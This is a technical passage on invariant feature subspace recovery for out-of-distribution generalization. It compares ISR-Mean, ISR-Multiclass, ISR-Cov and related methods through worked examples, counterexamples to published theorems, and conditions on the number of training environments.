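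The same condition appears in the theory of Zhou and colleagues, who distinguish how far the environments differ from how many directions they differ in. They measure how far by the largest gap between environments in any one spurious coordinate. To measure how many directions, they sum the matrices (μ_e − μ_e')(μ_e − μ_e')ᵀ over all pairs of environments and take the smallest eigenvalue. This sum is E² times the covariance matrix of the spurious means, so its smallest eigenvalue is positive exactly when the means are affinely spanning. They warn that the gap can be large even when the means hardly vary in some spurious directions.

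### Three means on a line

Suppose the three spurious means are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). There are d_s + 1 environments, as many as the theorem requires, but the means lie on a line.

| | Means (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0) | Means (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap in one coordinate | 2 | 2 |
| Largest eigenvalue of the summed matrix | 12 | 12 |
| Smallest eigenvalue of the summed matrix | 4 | 0 |
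| Directions with zero variance in the data | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and all their combinations |

The environments differ as much as before by the first two measures. The class means of x are now (1, 3, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (1, 1, 2), which differ only along (0, 1, −1). The inner product of x with (0, 1, 1) is z_c + z_e1 + z_e2, and its class mean is 3 in all three environments because the two spurious means always add up to 2.

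ISR-Mean has to keep one direction, but every direction in a plane has zero variance. Which one it keeps depends on how the eigenvector routine breaks ties if the means are exact, and on sampling noise if they are estimated from finite data.

If the spurious variance is the same in all three environments, no method could do better than ISR-Mean. The earlier argument from two indistinguishable worlds applies whenever at least one spurious direction is perpendicular to all the differences between means, and (1, 1) is such a direction. So in the equal-variance case, ISR-Mean succeeds whenever any method can.

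If the variances were instead 1, 4 and 1, IRM would find the optimal invariant predictor even though the means lie on a line. A spurious solution to IRM's constraint requires the variance to be an affine function of the mean, so the middle variance would have to be 1, the average of the outer two. Wang and colleagues say that ISR-Mean requires fewer assumptions than IRM. This is a fair comparison of the two theorems, but it does not mean that ISR-Mean succeeds wherever IRM does.

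### Too few environments

With only environments 1 and 2 of the running example, the spurious means are (2, 0) and (0, 2) and the variances are 1 and 4. The two class means, (1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 2), differ only along (0, 1, −1), so they have zero variance along every direction perpendicular to it. These directions again form the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1).

If the method keeps (0, 1, 1), the classifier uses the sign of z_c + z_e1 + z_e2. The positive-class mean of this sum is 3 in both training environments. In a test environment with spurious mean (−2, −2), it is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3, which has the wrong sign. With a spurious variance of 1, accuracy falls from 95.8% in environment 1 to 4.2%.

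After centring, E class means span at most E − 1 directions, however precisely we estimate them. The extra eigenvalues are therefore exactly zero, and more data from the same two environments would not help us choose between the candidate directions.

The two papers describe different procedures for this case, but the rule is the same. The 2022 algorithm keeps the d_c directions with the lowest variance. The main text of the 2023 paper finds the d_s directions with the highest variance and keeps everything perpendicular to them. The eigenvectors of C are perpendicular to one another, so removing the top d_s leaves exactly the bottom d_c. This is also true when E ≤ d_s, although Wang and colleagues say in the 2023 main text that the two procedures are not equivalent under that condition.

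The main change is in the proof in the 2023 appendix, where the recommendation is to remove only the directions in which the class means vary. If the spurious means are affinely independent, there are E − 1 of these, so the method keeps d − (E − 1) directions, which is more than d_c. The kept subspace always contains the kernel of Bᵀ, so the method loses no invariant information, but it also keeps d_s − E + 1 dimensions of spurious information.

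In the example, this rule keeps both (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), so the classifier can use z_c and the sum z_e1 + z_e2. ERM uses both because both predict the label in the training data. With equal amounts of data from the two environments, logistic regression gives a score proportional to z_c + 0.39(z_e1 + z_e2).

| What the method keeps | Feature or score | Accuracy in environment 1 | Accuracy in environment 2 | Accuracy at spurious mean (−2, −2), variance 1 |
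|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 rule, lucky tie: (1, 0, 0) | z_c | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 2022 rule, unlucky tie: (0, 1, 1) | z_c + z_e1 + z_e2 | 95.8% | 84.1% | 4.2% |
| 2022 rule, unlucky tie: (−1, 1, 1) | z_e1 + z_e2 | 92.1% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| 2023 appendix rule: the whole plane | z_c + 0.39(z_e1 + z_e2) | 94.1% | 88.4% | 31% |

The 2022 rule can give either the right answer or a purely spurious feature, depending on an arbitrary choice, while the appendix rule gives a definite answer that is moderately wrong. The appendix rule also changes gradually as environments are added. With a single environment, the class means cannot vary, so the rule keeps every direction and amounts to ordinary ERM. Each further environment removes at most one direction. Once the means are affinely spanning, only the invariant directions are left, and the two rules agree.

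Even partial removal protects against some large changes. The appendix rule's features have the same class means in any environment whose spurious mean lies on the line through (2, 0) and (0, 2). In a new environment with spurious mean (−3, 5) and variance 1, the two coordinates still add up to 2, so accuracy is 94.1%, as in environment 1. The classifier that was best in environment 1, 2z_c + 4z_e1, has an accuracy of 1.3% in the new one. The rule protects the class means of the kept features from shifts of any size in the directions that training has exposed, but not from shifts in other directions.

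The image and text datasets in both papers have two environments each, so ISR-Mean can find only one spurious direction in them. Wang and colleagues therefore set d_s to 1 in those experiments, although the features of a large neural network may have more than one spurious dimension.

### Using every class

ISR-Mean uses the mean of only one class, which loses no information as long as the two class means are opposite. Rosenfeld and colleagues made them opposite only to simplify their calculations. When the class means move in different directions, they reveal more of the spurious space, so a method that uses every class can need fewer environments.

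Balasubramaniam, Wang and Zhao (2022), in *Invariant Feature Subspace Recovery for Multi-Class Classification*, used this to extend ISR-Mean to k classes. In their model, given label y, the invariant features have mean μ_y and the spurious features have mean μ_ye, which can depend on the class and the environment in any way. The mean of x for class y in environment e is then Aμ_y + Bμ_ye.

ISR-Multiclass applies the earlier idea to each class in turn:

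1. For each class, compute its mean in every environment, centre these E means, and apply PCA.
2. Keep the E − 1 eigenvectors with the highest variance from each class. These are the directions in which that class moved.
3. Put the k(E − 1) eigenvectors side by side in one matrix and apply a singular value decomposition. This finds the perpendicular directions that the columns span and attaches to each a number, its singular value, which is zero for any direction the columns miss.
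4. Discard the d_s directions with the largest singular values and fit a linear classifier on everything perpendicular to them.

We have to centre the means within each class. The difference between the means of one class in two environments is B(μ_ye − μ_ye'), which contains only spurious features. The difference between the means of two classes also contains A(μ_y − μ_y'), the invariant signal that the classifier needs. If we centred all the means together, the method would remove this signal along with the spurious features.

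The combining in step 3 is also necessary. A direction may be spurious for one class and stable for another, but the class of a new example is unknown, so the classifier can't apply a separate projection to each class. It has to discard every direction in which any class moved.

The count follows from steps 2 and 3. Each class contributes at most E − 1 independent directions, so k classes contribute at most k(E − 1). Covering d_s dimensions requires k(E − 1) ≥ d_s, or

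E ≥ ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With d_s = 5, ISR-Mean needs six environments. ISR-Multiclass could manage with four for two classes, three for three or four classes, and two for five or more. With 100 spurious dimensions and ten classes, the minimum falls from 101 environments to 11.

A small change to the running example shows the reduction in the number of environments needed. The example now uses only environments 1 and 2. The positive class is unchanged, but the negative class has spurious mean (−2, 0) in environment 1 and (0, 0) in environment 2. The positive-class mean of x moves from (1, 3, 0) to (1, 1, 2), along (0, −1, 1). The negative-class mean moves from (−1, −3, 0) to (−1, −1, 0), along (0, 1, 0). Only multiples of (1, 0, 0) are perpendicular to both movements, so two environments are enough to recover z_c, where ISR-Mean needed three.

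### Why the multiclass theorem needs a stronger assumption

Theorem 3 in the 2023 paper states that ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 environments are sufficient if the mixing map is injective and the spurious means satisfy Assumption 4. This assumption requires the means μ_ye, taken over all classes and environments, to span min(Ek, d_s) dimensions. It is too weak because it constrains the means themselves, while the algorithm uses only how each class's mean changes between environments.

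Environments 1 and 2 of the original running example are a counterexample. They have d_s = k = E = 2, so the required number of environments, ⌈2/2⌉ + 1 = 2, is met. The spurious means are as follows:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive class | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) |
| Negative class | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | (2, −2) |

The four means span both spurious dimensions, and min(Ek, d_s) = min(4, 2) = 2, so Assumption 4 holds. But the two changes lie on the same line, so the matrix in step 3 has two parallel columns and only one positive singular value, instead of the two stated in the theorem. The direction (0, 1, 1) is again not removed, with the same consequences as before. If the spurious variances were equal, the theorem would fail for any algorithm, because the argument from two indistinguishable worlds would also apply here.

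Wang and colleagues note, when they introduce the multiclass model, that opposite class means raise the count to d_s + 1, but Assumption 4 does not exclude such means. In the proof, they show that the combined matrix has rank at most k(E − 1), which makes k(E − 1) ≥ d_s necessary. They then state that the rank is "capped at" d_s and conclude that d_s singular values are positive. This leaves a gap, because an upper limit on the rank does not establish that the rank reaches it.

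They also remark that Assumption 4 reduces to Assumption 1 when there is only one class, but neither assumption implies the other. The means (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) span two dimensions, as Assumption 4 requires, but violate Assumption 1 because they lie on a line. The means (1, 0) and (2, 0) are affinely independent, so they satisfy Assumption 1, but they violate Assumption 4 because they span only one dimension of a two-dimensional spurious space.

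The correct condition is that the within-class differences μ_ye − μ_ye', taken over all classes and pairs of environments, span the spurious space. The proof is the same as for ISR-Mean. If no class mean moves along a direction v between environments, then Bᵀv is perpendicular to all these differences. If the differences span the spurious space, it follows that Bᵀv = 0.

This condition also fails when a change of environment shifts every class mean by the same amount, as a change of lighting might do to photographs of every species. The k classes together then reveal only the E − 1 directions that one class would reveal alone, so d_s + 1 environments are needed however many classes there are. Having more classes therefore reduces the number of environments needed only if the classes respond differently to a change of environment. In their simulations, Wang and colleagues draw a separate random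 mean for each class in each environment. The within-class differences then span the spurious space with probability one whenever k(E − 1) ≥ d_s, so the simulations could not have exposed the problem.

A separate weakness of the algorithm is that step 2 takes E − 1 eigenvectors from every class, even when the class moved in fewer directions. If a class does not move at all, its eigenvectors are arbitrary and may point along an invariant feature. Extra environments can cause the same problem, although they do not harm ISR-Mean. With two classes, four environments and the three-dimensional data of the running example, step 2 takes three eigenvectors per class, which span the whole data space, including (1, 0, 0). All three singular values then equal √2, and the method may discard z_c.

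A simpler procedure avoids this by computing the matrix C for each class separately, adding the k matrices, and keeping the directions that the sum sends to zero. An eigenvector along which a class did not move contributes nothing to the sum. The kernel of the sum equals the kernel of Bᵀ exactly when the within-class differences span the spurious space.

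## Recovery from class covariances

ISR-Mean learns at most one new spurious direction from each additional environment, because the difference between two class means is a single vector. ISR-Cov compares the covariance of one class in two environments. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, one such comparison reveals every spurious direction, so two environments are enough. This works because the model gives all the spurious features the same variance, so any change in it affects all of them. If the spurious covariance can change in other ways, some changes reveal only some of the spurious directions, and two environments may be too few.

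### The algorithm

ISR-Cov takes the same inputs as ISR-Mean, labelled data from E environments and the number of invariant features, d_c. Wang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. In each environment e, compute the covariance matrix Σ_e of the positive-class examples.
2. Choose two environments whose matrices differ, and subtract one matrix from the other to get ΔΣ = Σ_1 − Σ_2.
3. Find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of ΔΣ.
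4. Keep the d_c eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have the smallest absolute values, and make them the rows of a matrix P.
5. Replace every example x, from either class and any environment, with Px, and fit a linear classifier by ERM.

Step 4 uses absolute values because a difference of two covariance matrices can have negative eigenvalues. If the spurious variance is larger in the environment we subtract, all the non-zero eigenvalues are negative, and keeping the lowest ones would select spurious directions. ISR-Mean doesn't need absolute values because it works with a covariance matrix, whose eigenvalues are never negative, so the lowest are also the nearest to zero.

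As in ISR-Mean, step 1 has to separate the classes, because the covariance of a whole environment also includes the distance between its two class means, which depends on both kinds of feature. In environments 1 and 2 of the running example, the difference between the whole-environment covariances has the rows (0, 2, −2), (2, 5, −2) and (−2, −2, −7). This matrix has no zero eigenvalue. The nearest is about −0.50, and its eigenvector gives a feature that mixes z_c with both spurious features. With unlimited data, using only the positive class loses no information, because both classes in an environment have the same covariance.

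### Why two environments are enough

Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues states that, with unlimited data, ΔΣ has exactly d_c zero eigenvalues and the fitted classifier is the optimal invariant predictor. The theorem assumes an injective mixing map and at least one pair of environments with different spurious variances.

The covariance of the positive class in environment e is σ_c² AAᵀ + σ_e² BBᵀ. The invariant part is the same in every environment, so it cancels:

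ΔΣ = (σ_1² − σ_2²) BBᵀ.

The scalar multiplying BBᵀ is nonzero, so ΔΣv = 0 exactly when BBᵀv = 0. If BBᵀv = 0, then ‖Bᵀv‖² = vᵀBBᵀv = 0, so Bᵀv = 0. Conversely, if Bᵀv = 0, then BBᵀv = 0. Therefore ΔΣ and Bᵀ have the same kernel.

That is the same d_c-dimensional subspace that ISR-Mean finds, so the rest of the proof also applies here, and ERM on the kept features gives the optimal invariant predictor.

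The spurious means do not appear in this argument, so they can take any values. They can even be identical in the two environments, in which case the class means are also identical and give ISR-Mean no information. Like ISR-Mean, ISR-Cov takes less computation than IRM, since it needs only an eigenvector calculation and a convex fit.

### Three methods on the same data

In the running example, the spurious variance is 1 in environment 1 and 4 in environment 2. Subtracting the positive-class covariances gives

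ΔΣ = −3 · diag(0, 1, 1),

where diag lists the diagonal entries of a matrix that is zero elsewhere. The eigenvalues are 0, −3 and −3. ISR-Cov keeps the eigenvector (1, 0, 0), which picks out x_1 = z_c, and logistic regression on x_1 gives the optimal invariant predictor, 2z_c.

On the same two environments, IRM's constraint accepts a score that uses spurious features, and ISR-Mean may keep a wrong direction.

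| Method | Score | Accuracy in environment 1 | Accuracy in environment 2 | Accuracy at spurious mean (−2, −2), variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, a score that satisfies its constraint | 2z_c + (4/17)z_e1 + (16/17)z_e2 | 86.7% | 91.8% | 43.7% |
| ISR-Mean, unlucky tie | z_c + z_e1 + z_e2 | 95.8% | 84.1% | 4.2% |
| ISR-Cov | 2z_c | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

ISR-Cov has the lowest average accuracy on the two training environments. Someone choosing between these classifiers using held-out data from those environments would therefore reject the only one that works in the new environment.

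### The role of a single spurious variance

The model gives the spurious features the isotropic covariance σ_e² I, meaning their variance is the same in every direction. Changing σ_e² changes the variance of every combination of these features, so ΔΣ has rank d_s, whereas the difference between two class means is a single vector and gives only one direction.

For photographs, this strong assumption would mean that if the variance of the scenery is four times as large at one camera site as at another, so is the variance of the lighting, the camera angle and every other spurious property. Wang and colleagues' 2023 version lets the spurious mean vary freely by class and environment, but it keeps the single variance and restates Theorem 2 unchanged.

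The spurious covariances in different environments must be multiples of one another, but the spurious features need not have equal variances or zero correlations within an environment. Suppose the spurious covariance is σ_e² S, where S is any fixed invertible covariance matrix. We can then recode z_e so that its covariance is σ_e² I and adjust B to compensate, which leaves x unchanged.

To see what happens without this assumption, let the spurious features in environment e have an arbitrary covariance matrix S_e. The calculation above becomes

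ΔΣ = B(S_1 − S_2)Bᵀ.

ISR-Cov recovers the invariant features if and only if S_1 − S_2 is invertible, meaning that it sends no non-zero vector to zero. (If it is not invertible, the method can still succeed by luck.) The proof takes two steps:

- **Invertible differences are enough.** Suppose ΔΣv = 0. Because B is injective, (S_1 − S_2)Bᵀv = 0. If S_1 − S_2 is invertible, it follows that Bᵀv = 0, so the kernel of ΔΣ contains only the directions we want.
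- **Other differences leave a spurious feature behind.** Suppose (S_1 − S_2)w = 0 for some non-zero w. Since Bᵀ has rank d_s, there is a v with Bᵀv = w. This v is in the kernel of ΔΣ, but the feature v · x contains the spurious feature w · z_e.

In general the kernel has d_c + d_s − rank(S_1 − S_2) dimensions. As with ISR-Mean, a learner who knows d_c can therefore detect the problem by counting zero eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues do not know d_s for the features of a neural network, so they tune it.

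The invariant features do not need equal variances either. Any covariance matrix for z_c cancels in the subtraction if it is the same in both environments. The covariance between z_c and z_e must also be the same in both. In the model it is zero, because z_c and z_e are independent given the label.

### Which differences are invertible

Five cases with two spurious features show what the condition allows. Each matrix is written as its list of rows.

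| S_1 | S_2 | S_1 − S_2 | Spurious features that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0), (0, 0) | all |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | (4, 0), (0, 1) | (−3, 0), (0, 0) | z_e2 |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | (2.5, 1.5), (1.5, 2.5) | (−1.5, −1.5), (−1.5, −1.5) | z_e1 − z_e2 |
| (1, 0), (0, 4) | (4, 0), (0, 1) | (−3, 0), (0, 3) | none |
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) | (0, −0.5), (−0.5, 0) | none |

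ISR-Cov cannot recover the invariant subspace when every environment has the same spurious covariance, however far apart the class means are. In the running example, environments 1 and 3 both have spurious variance 1, so ΔΣ is zero and every direction is in its kernel. Adding environments with the same spurious covariance does not help ISR-Cov, whereas ISR-Mean would succeed once the means affinely span the spurious space. Slightly different variances are enough in theory but make recovery unreliable with finite data.

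Now suppose only the first spurious feature's variance changes between environments. The spurious covariance is diag(1, 1) in environment 1 and diag(4, 1) in environment 2, and the means are still (2, 0) and (0, 2). The covariances of the data then differ by ΔΣ = diag(0, −3, 0), whose kernel is the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The method has to keep one direction from this plane, but ΔΣ does not determine which one.

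If the method keeps the direction (0, 0, 1), the classifier uses the sign of x_3 = z_e2. That sign predicts the label correctly 50% of the time in environment 1, no better than chance, and 97.7% of the time in environment 2, so ERM gives x_3 a positive weight. In a new environment with spurious mean (0, −2) and variance 1, the classifier's accuracy is 2.3%. The class mean of x_3 differs between the training environments, so a method that combined means and covariances could remove this direction.

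In the third row of the table, the variances of both z_e1 and z_e2 rise from 1 to 2.5, but ISR-Cov still keeps their difference, z_e1 − z_e2. The two features also become correlated, and the variance of the difference stays at 2. Its covariance with every other spurious feature also stays the same. Checking that each spurious feature's variance changes is therefore not enough to show that ISR-Cov removes them all.

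In the fourth row, one variance rises from 1 to 4 while the other falls from 4 to 1. The difference ΔΣ = diag(0, −3, 3) is indefinite, meaning that it has both positive and negative eigenvalues. The variance of z_e1 + z_e2 is 5 in both environments, so this feature looks stable on its own. ISR-Cov still removes it because ΔΣ has only one zero eigenvalue.

This is because having a stable variance is a weaker condition than being in the kernel. The variance of w · z_e is the same in both environments when wᵀ(S_1 − S_2)w = 0. ISR-Cov keeps w · z_e only when (S_1 − S_2)w = 0, which also requires its covariance with every spurious feature to stay the same. Here the covariance between z_e1 + z_e2 and z_e1 is the variance of z_e1, which changes.

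In the last row, the covariance between the two features rises from 0 to 0.5 while their variances stay the same. The difference between the covariance matrices has eigenvalues 0.5 and −0.5, so it is invertible and ISR-Cov succeeds.

If we drew the entries of two covariance matrices from continuous distributions, with no further structure, their difference would be invertible with probability one. Real changes may be structured in ways that make the difference singular. For example, a new camera site might have more variable lighting but the same variety of vegetation, which would leave a spurious feature in the recovered subspace.

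### Counting environments when changes are partial

Suppose each new environment changes the spurious covariance in at most r directions, so that S_e − S_1 has rank at most r. A spurious feature w · z_e escapes every comparison if

(S_e − S_1)w = 0 for e = 2, …, E.

Comparing two of the later environments with each other adds no further condition, because S_e − S_e' is the difference between S_e − S_1 and S_e' − S_1. Each of the E − 1 equations imposes at most r independent linear conditions on w. If r(E − 1) is less than d_s, there are fewer conditions than unknowns, so some non-zero w satisfies them all. Removing every spurious feature therefore requires r(E − 1) ≥ d_s, or

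E ≥ ⌈d_s/r⌉ + 1.

| Directions changed by each environment (r) | Minimum number of environments when d_s = 100 |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2 |
| 50 | 3 |
| 10 | 11 |
| 1 | 101 |

The two-environment result of Theorem 2 is the case r = d_s. When r = 1, the number of environments is d_s + 1, as for ISR-Mean. The formula has the same form as the one for ISR-Multiclass, in which each additional environment reveals up to k directions, one per class.

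This number is necessary but not always sufficient, because the changes also have to cover different directions. If every new environment makes the same ten spurious features more variable, the other 90 remain no matter how many environments we collect.

The published algorithm can't reach this minimum in general, because it uses only one pair of environments. Two environments that each differ from environment 1 in at most r directions differ from each other in at most 2r. With d_s = 100 and r = 10, any pair leaves at least 80 spurious directions in the kernel, even if eleven environments together are enough to remove them all.

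### Averaging over pairs of environments

Wang and colleagues also propose a robust version that uses several pairs of environments to reduce sampling noise, and they run this version in their experiments. When two spurious variances are close, noise can make the non-zero eigenvalues of ΔΣ hard to distinguish from the zero ones. The robust version applies steps 2 to 4 to many pairs of environments with different covariances, giving one d_c-dimensional subspace per pair. It then averages these subspaces and fits the classifier to the data projected onto the averaged subspace.

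Wang and colleagues average the subspaces with the flag mean, which they take from *Finding the Subspace Mean or Median to Fit Your Need* (Marrinan, Beveridge and colleagues, 2014). *The Flag Median and FlagIRLS* (Mankovich, King and colleagues, 2022) defines the flag mean as the subspace with the smallest total squared chordal distance to the given ones. The squared chordal distance between two subspaces is the sum of the squared sines of the angles between them. To compute the flag mean, we put perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace side by side in one matrix, apply a singular value decomposition, and keep the directions with the largest singular values.

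The flag mean can be described by scoring each direction with the sum of the squared cosines of its angles with all the subspaces. Each subspace that contains the direction adds 1 to its score, and each subspace perpendicular to it adds 0. The flag mean consists of the d_c mutually perpendicular directions with the highest total score.

In the isotropic model, taking the flag mean of the subspaces is a sensible way to handle noise, because every pair would give the same subspace with unlimited data. With finite data, the subspaces are noisy estimates of that one target. Marrinan and colleagues found that the flag mean is less sensitive to outliers than the Karcher mean, the most popular average of subspaces, and much faster to compute. However, in experiments by Mankovich and colleagues, outliers affected the flag mean more than the flag median, which minimizes total distance instead of total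 squared distance.

When the changes between environments are partial, the kernel for each pair of environments contains the invariant directions and also the spurious directions that the pair does not reveal. We therefore take the intersection of these kernels to keep only the directions that lie in all of them.

The flag mean can give a different answer. Take the mixing map of the running example and five environments in which z_e1 has variances 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, while z_e2 has variance 1 in the first four and 4 in the fifth. There are ten pairs:

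- In the four pairs that include environment 5, both variances differ. The kernel contains only the multiples of (1, 0, 0), so each pair gives the right answer.
- In the other six pairs, only the variance of z_e1 differs. The kernel is the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the algorithm has to keep one direction from it.

If all six ties are resolved as (0, 0, 1), that direction scores 6 and (1, 0, 0) scores 4. The flag mean is then (0, 0, 1), the direction of the purely spurious feature z_e2. The intersection of the ten kernels is (1, 0, 0), so any one of the four informative pairs would have done better alone than the average of all ten. Breaking the ties at random would usually do less damage, but the average would still tend to tilt away from (1, 0, 0).

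The algorithm fails partly because it keeps only d_c directions from each pair. If each pair contributed its whole kernel, (1, 0, 0) would score 10 and (0, 0, 1) would score 6, and the flag mean would be correct. Using whole kernels always works with exact covariances if the intersection of the kernels has dimension d_c, because only directions in every kernel can reach the maximum score.

With noisy covariances, the margin can be small. If a spurious feature's variance changes in only one of E environments, a fraction 2/E of the pairs expose it. With ten environments, the feature scores 36 out of 45. Robustness to outliers is then a disadvantage, since the few pairs that differ from the rest contain the information we need.

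A more direct approach is to add up the squares of the difference matrices:

M = Σ (ΔΣ)², where the sum runs over all pairs of environments.

For any v, vᵀMv is the sum of the squared lengths ‖ΔΣv‖², so it is zero only if every difference matrix sends v to zero. The kernel of M is therefore the intersection of the difference matrices' kernels. In the five-environment example, M = diag(0, 50, 36), whose kernel is spanned by (1, 0, 0). The differences must be squared because positive and negative ones could otherwise cancel.

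ISR-Multiclass already works in a similar way. Wang and colleagues say that the flag mean motivated its singular value decomposition. They apply the decomposition to the spurious directions found from each class and discard the span of those directions, which is the same as keeping the intersection of what remains for each class. ISR-Cov's robust version instead applies the decomposition to the directions to be kept, which produces an average.

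### The algorithm of Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues independently published a very similar method in Appendix C of the second version of their paper, in November 2021. Wang and colleagues noticed it while finishing their own paper and describe it as concurrent work. It is the simple method that Chen and colleagues called brittle, and it has four steps:

1. Subtract the positive-class covariance in one environment from that in another.
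2. Find perpendicular unit vectors that span the columns of the difference, and make them the columns of a matrix Q. These vectors span the same space as the columns of B.
3. Use I − QQᵀ to remove those directions from the positive-class mean and covariance, which gives μ' and Σ'.
4. Return the linear classifier with weights Σ'†μ', where † denotes the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix on the directions that it does not send to zero.

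In the running example, Q has the columns (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so μ' = (1, 0, 0) and Σ' = diag(1, 0, 0). The weights are (1, 0, 0), and the classifier predicts the sign of x_1, as the optimal invariant predictor does.

This method differs from ISR-Cov mainly in the last step, where it uses a formula that depends only on the positive class instead of fitting a classifier to labelled examples from both classes. The formula is correct because the two classes have opposite means, equal covariances and, in this version of the model, equal frequencies. If the classes had different frequencies, the formula would also need a bias term, which logistic regression would learn from the data.

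Chen and colleagues make a different assumption about the spurious covariance. They set

S_e = S̄_e + G_eG_eᵀ,

where S̄_e is an arbitrary covariance matrix, which an adversary could choose, and G_e is a d_s × d_s matrix of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Theorem C.1 states that the algorithm then returns the optimal invariant predictor.

This is true because of the random term. The determinant of S_1 − S_2 is a polynomial in the entries of G_1 and G_2 that is not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set of probability zero. S_1 − S_2 is therefore invertible with probability one. The theorem's statement omits the qualification "with probability one", but the theorem needs it.

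Neither set of assumptions implies the other, although Wang and colleagues describe those of Chen and colleagues as stricter than their own. Random noise almost never produces an isotropic covariance when there are two or more spurious features, so the model of Chen and colleagues excludes the case that Theorem 2 covers. But it allows spurious covariances of almost any shape, and any fixed invertible covariance for the invariant features. Both sets of assumptions guarantee an invertible difference, which is all the subtraction needs, and both rule out partial changes.

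The main algorithm of Chen and colleagues needs more environments because a direction can have a stable variance without belonging to the kernel. The algorithm looks for projections of the data whose covariances match across a group of environments. When one spurious variance rises from 1 to 4 and the other falls from 4 to 1, a projection that includes z_e1 + z_e2 passes this test, although subtracting the covariance matrices would rule it out. Their proof therefore uses three environments in its final round, so that with probability one no spurious feature matches across all of them. They accept the need for more environments because feature matching also applies to neural networks and realistic datasets.

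## Which changes each method can detect, and using both

ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov both search for the directions perpendicular to every column of B, but they detect different changes between environments. The table gives each method's conditions when the spurious features in environment e may have any mean μ_e and any covariance matrix S_e.

| | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|
| What must vary | The spurious means, enough for their differences to span all d_s dimensions | The spurious covariance, enough for S_1 − S_2 to be invertible |
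| What may stay constant | The spurious covariance | The spurious means |
| Fewest environments | d_s + 1 | 2 |
| What the method may wrongly keep | A spurious feature with the same class mean in every environment | A spurious feature with the same variance, and the same covariance with every other spurious feature, in both environments |

In the original model, where S_e = σ_e² I, the condition for ISR-Cov is simply that the two spurious variances differ.

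### Four cases

The cases below use the running example's mixing map, x = (z_c, z_c + z_e1, z_e2), with μ_c = σ_c = 1. The last three columns list the spurious features that each test fails to rule out. "Both" means keeping only the directions that pass both tests.

| What changes | Spurious means | Spurious covariances | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means span the space, variances are equal | (2, 0), (0, 2), (0, 0) | I, I, I | none | all | none |
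| Means lie on a line, variances differ | (2, 0), (1, 1), (0, 2) | I, 4I, I | z_e1 + z_e2 | none | none |
| Mean changes only in z_e1, variance only in z_e2 | (2, 1), (0, 1) | diag(1, 1), diag(1, 4) | z_e2 | z_e1 | none |
| Nothing changes in z_e2 | (2, 1), (0, 1) | diag(1, 1), diag(4, 1) | z_e2 | z_e2 | z_e2 |

In the first two rows, one of the published algorithms works on its own. A learner who knows d_c can tell which one by counting zero eigenvalues.

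In the third row, either algorithm alone could return a bad classifier. The positive-class means of x are (1, 3, 1) and (1, 1, 1), which differ only along (0, 1, 0), so ISR-Mean narrows the choice only to the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The covariance difference is diag(0, 0, −3), so ISR-Cov narrows it only to the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The two planes share only the multiples of (1, 0, 0), which isolate z_c. Using both methods, two environments are therefore enough to find the optimal invariant predictor.

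| Feature kept | Accuracy in environment 1 | Accuracy in environment 2 | Accuracy at spurious mean (−2, −2), covariance I |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISR-Mean, unlucky tie: z_e2 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 2.3% |
| ISR-Cov, unlucky tie: z_c + z_e1 | 98.3% | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| Both tests: z_c | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

If nothing changes in z_e2, no method can succeed, because swapping the roles of z_e2 and z_c would leave the training data unchanged. A learner who knows that d_c = 1 can see that two directions passed both tests, but needs data from a new environment to decide between them.

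### The joint condition

A spurious feature w · z_e passes both tests when w is perpendicular to every mean difference μ_e − μ_1 and every covariance difference S_e − S_1 sends w to zero. Because S_e − S_1 is symmetric, it sends w to zero exactly when w is perpendicular to all its columns. This gives the joint condition:

The two tests together recover the invariant features if and only if the mean differences and the columns of the covariance differences jointly span the spurious space.

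In the Gaussian model with arbitrary spurious covariances, no other method can succeed when this condition fails. In that case, some spurious feature w · z_e has the same mean and variance in every environment, and its covariances with the other spurious features are also the same. If we subtract a suitable fixed multiple of it from each of the others, the resulting features are independent of it given the label. We can then swap it with an informative invariant feature without changing the training data, as in the earlier argument about two indistinguishable worlds.

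If all spurious features have the same variance within each environment, the joint condition holds exactly when the means affinely span the space or the variance differs between at least two environments. At least one of the two published algorithms therefore works whenever any method can. Combining them helps only when the covariance changes in some spurious directions but not in others.

We can apply both tests at once by adding C, the covariance matrix of the class means, and M, the sum of the squared covariance differences. Neither matrix has negative eigenvalues, so their sum sends a vector to zero only if both matrices do. When the mean changes only in z_e1 and the variance only in z_e2, C = diag(0, 1, 0) and M = diag(0, 0, 9), so the kernel of C + M consists of the multiples of (1, 0, 0). The relative weight of the two matrices doesn't affect the kernel when the moments are exact.

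Running the algorithms one after the other is less reliable, so both comparisons have to use the full data. Suppose that only the mean of z_e1 and the covariance between z_e1 and z_e2 change between two environments. If we first remove the direction in which the class mean moved, only z_c and z_e2 remain, and their joint distribution is the same in both environments. A covariance comparison then cannot detect z_e2, because the only thing that changed about z_e2 was its covariance with z_e1, which we removed.

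A single comparison of raw second moments, the class averages of xxᵀ, doesn't work either. Each average equals the class covariance plus the outer product of the class mean with itself, which mixes invariant and spurious contributions. In the third row of the table of cases, the difference between the two raw second moments has determinant 12, so it sends no non-zero vector to zero, and even the correct direction fails the test.

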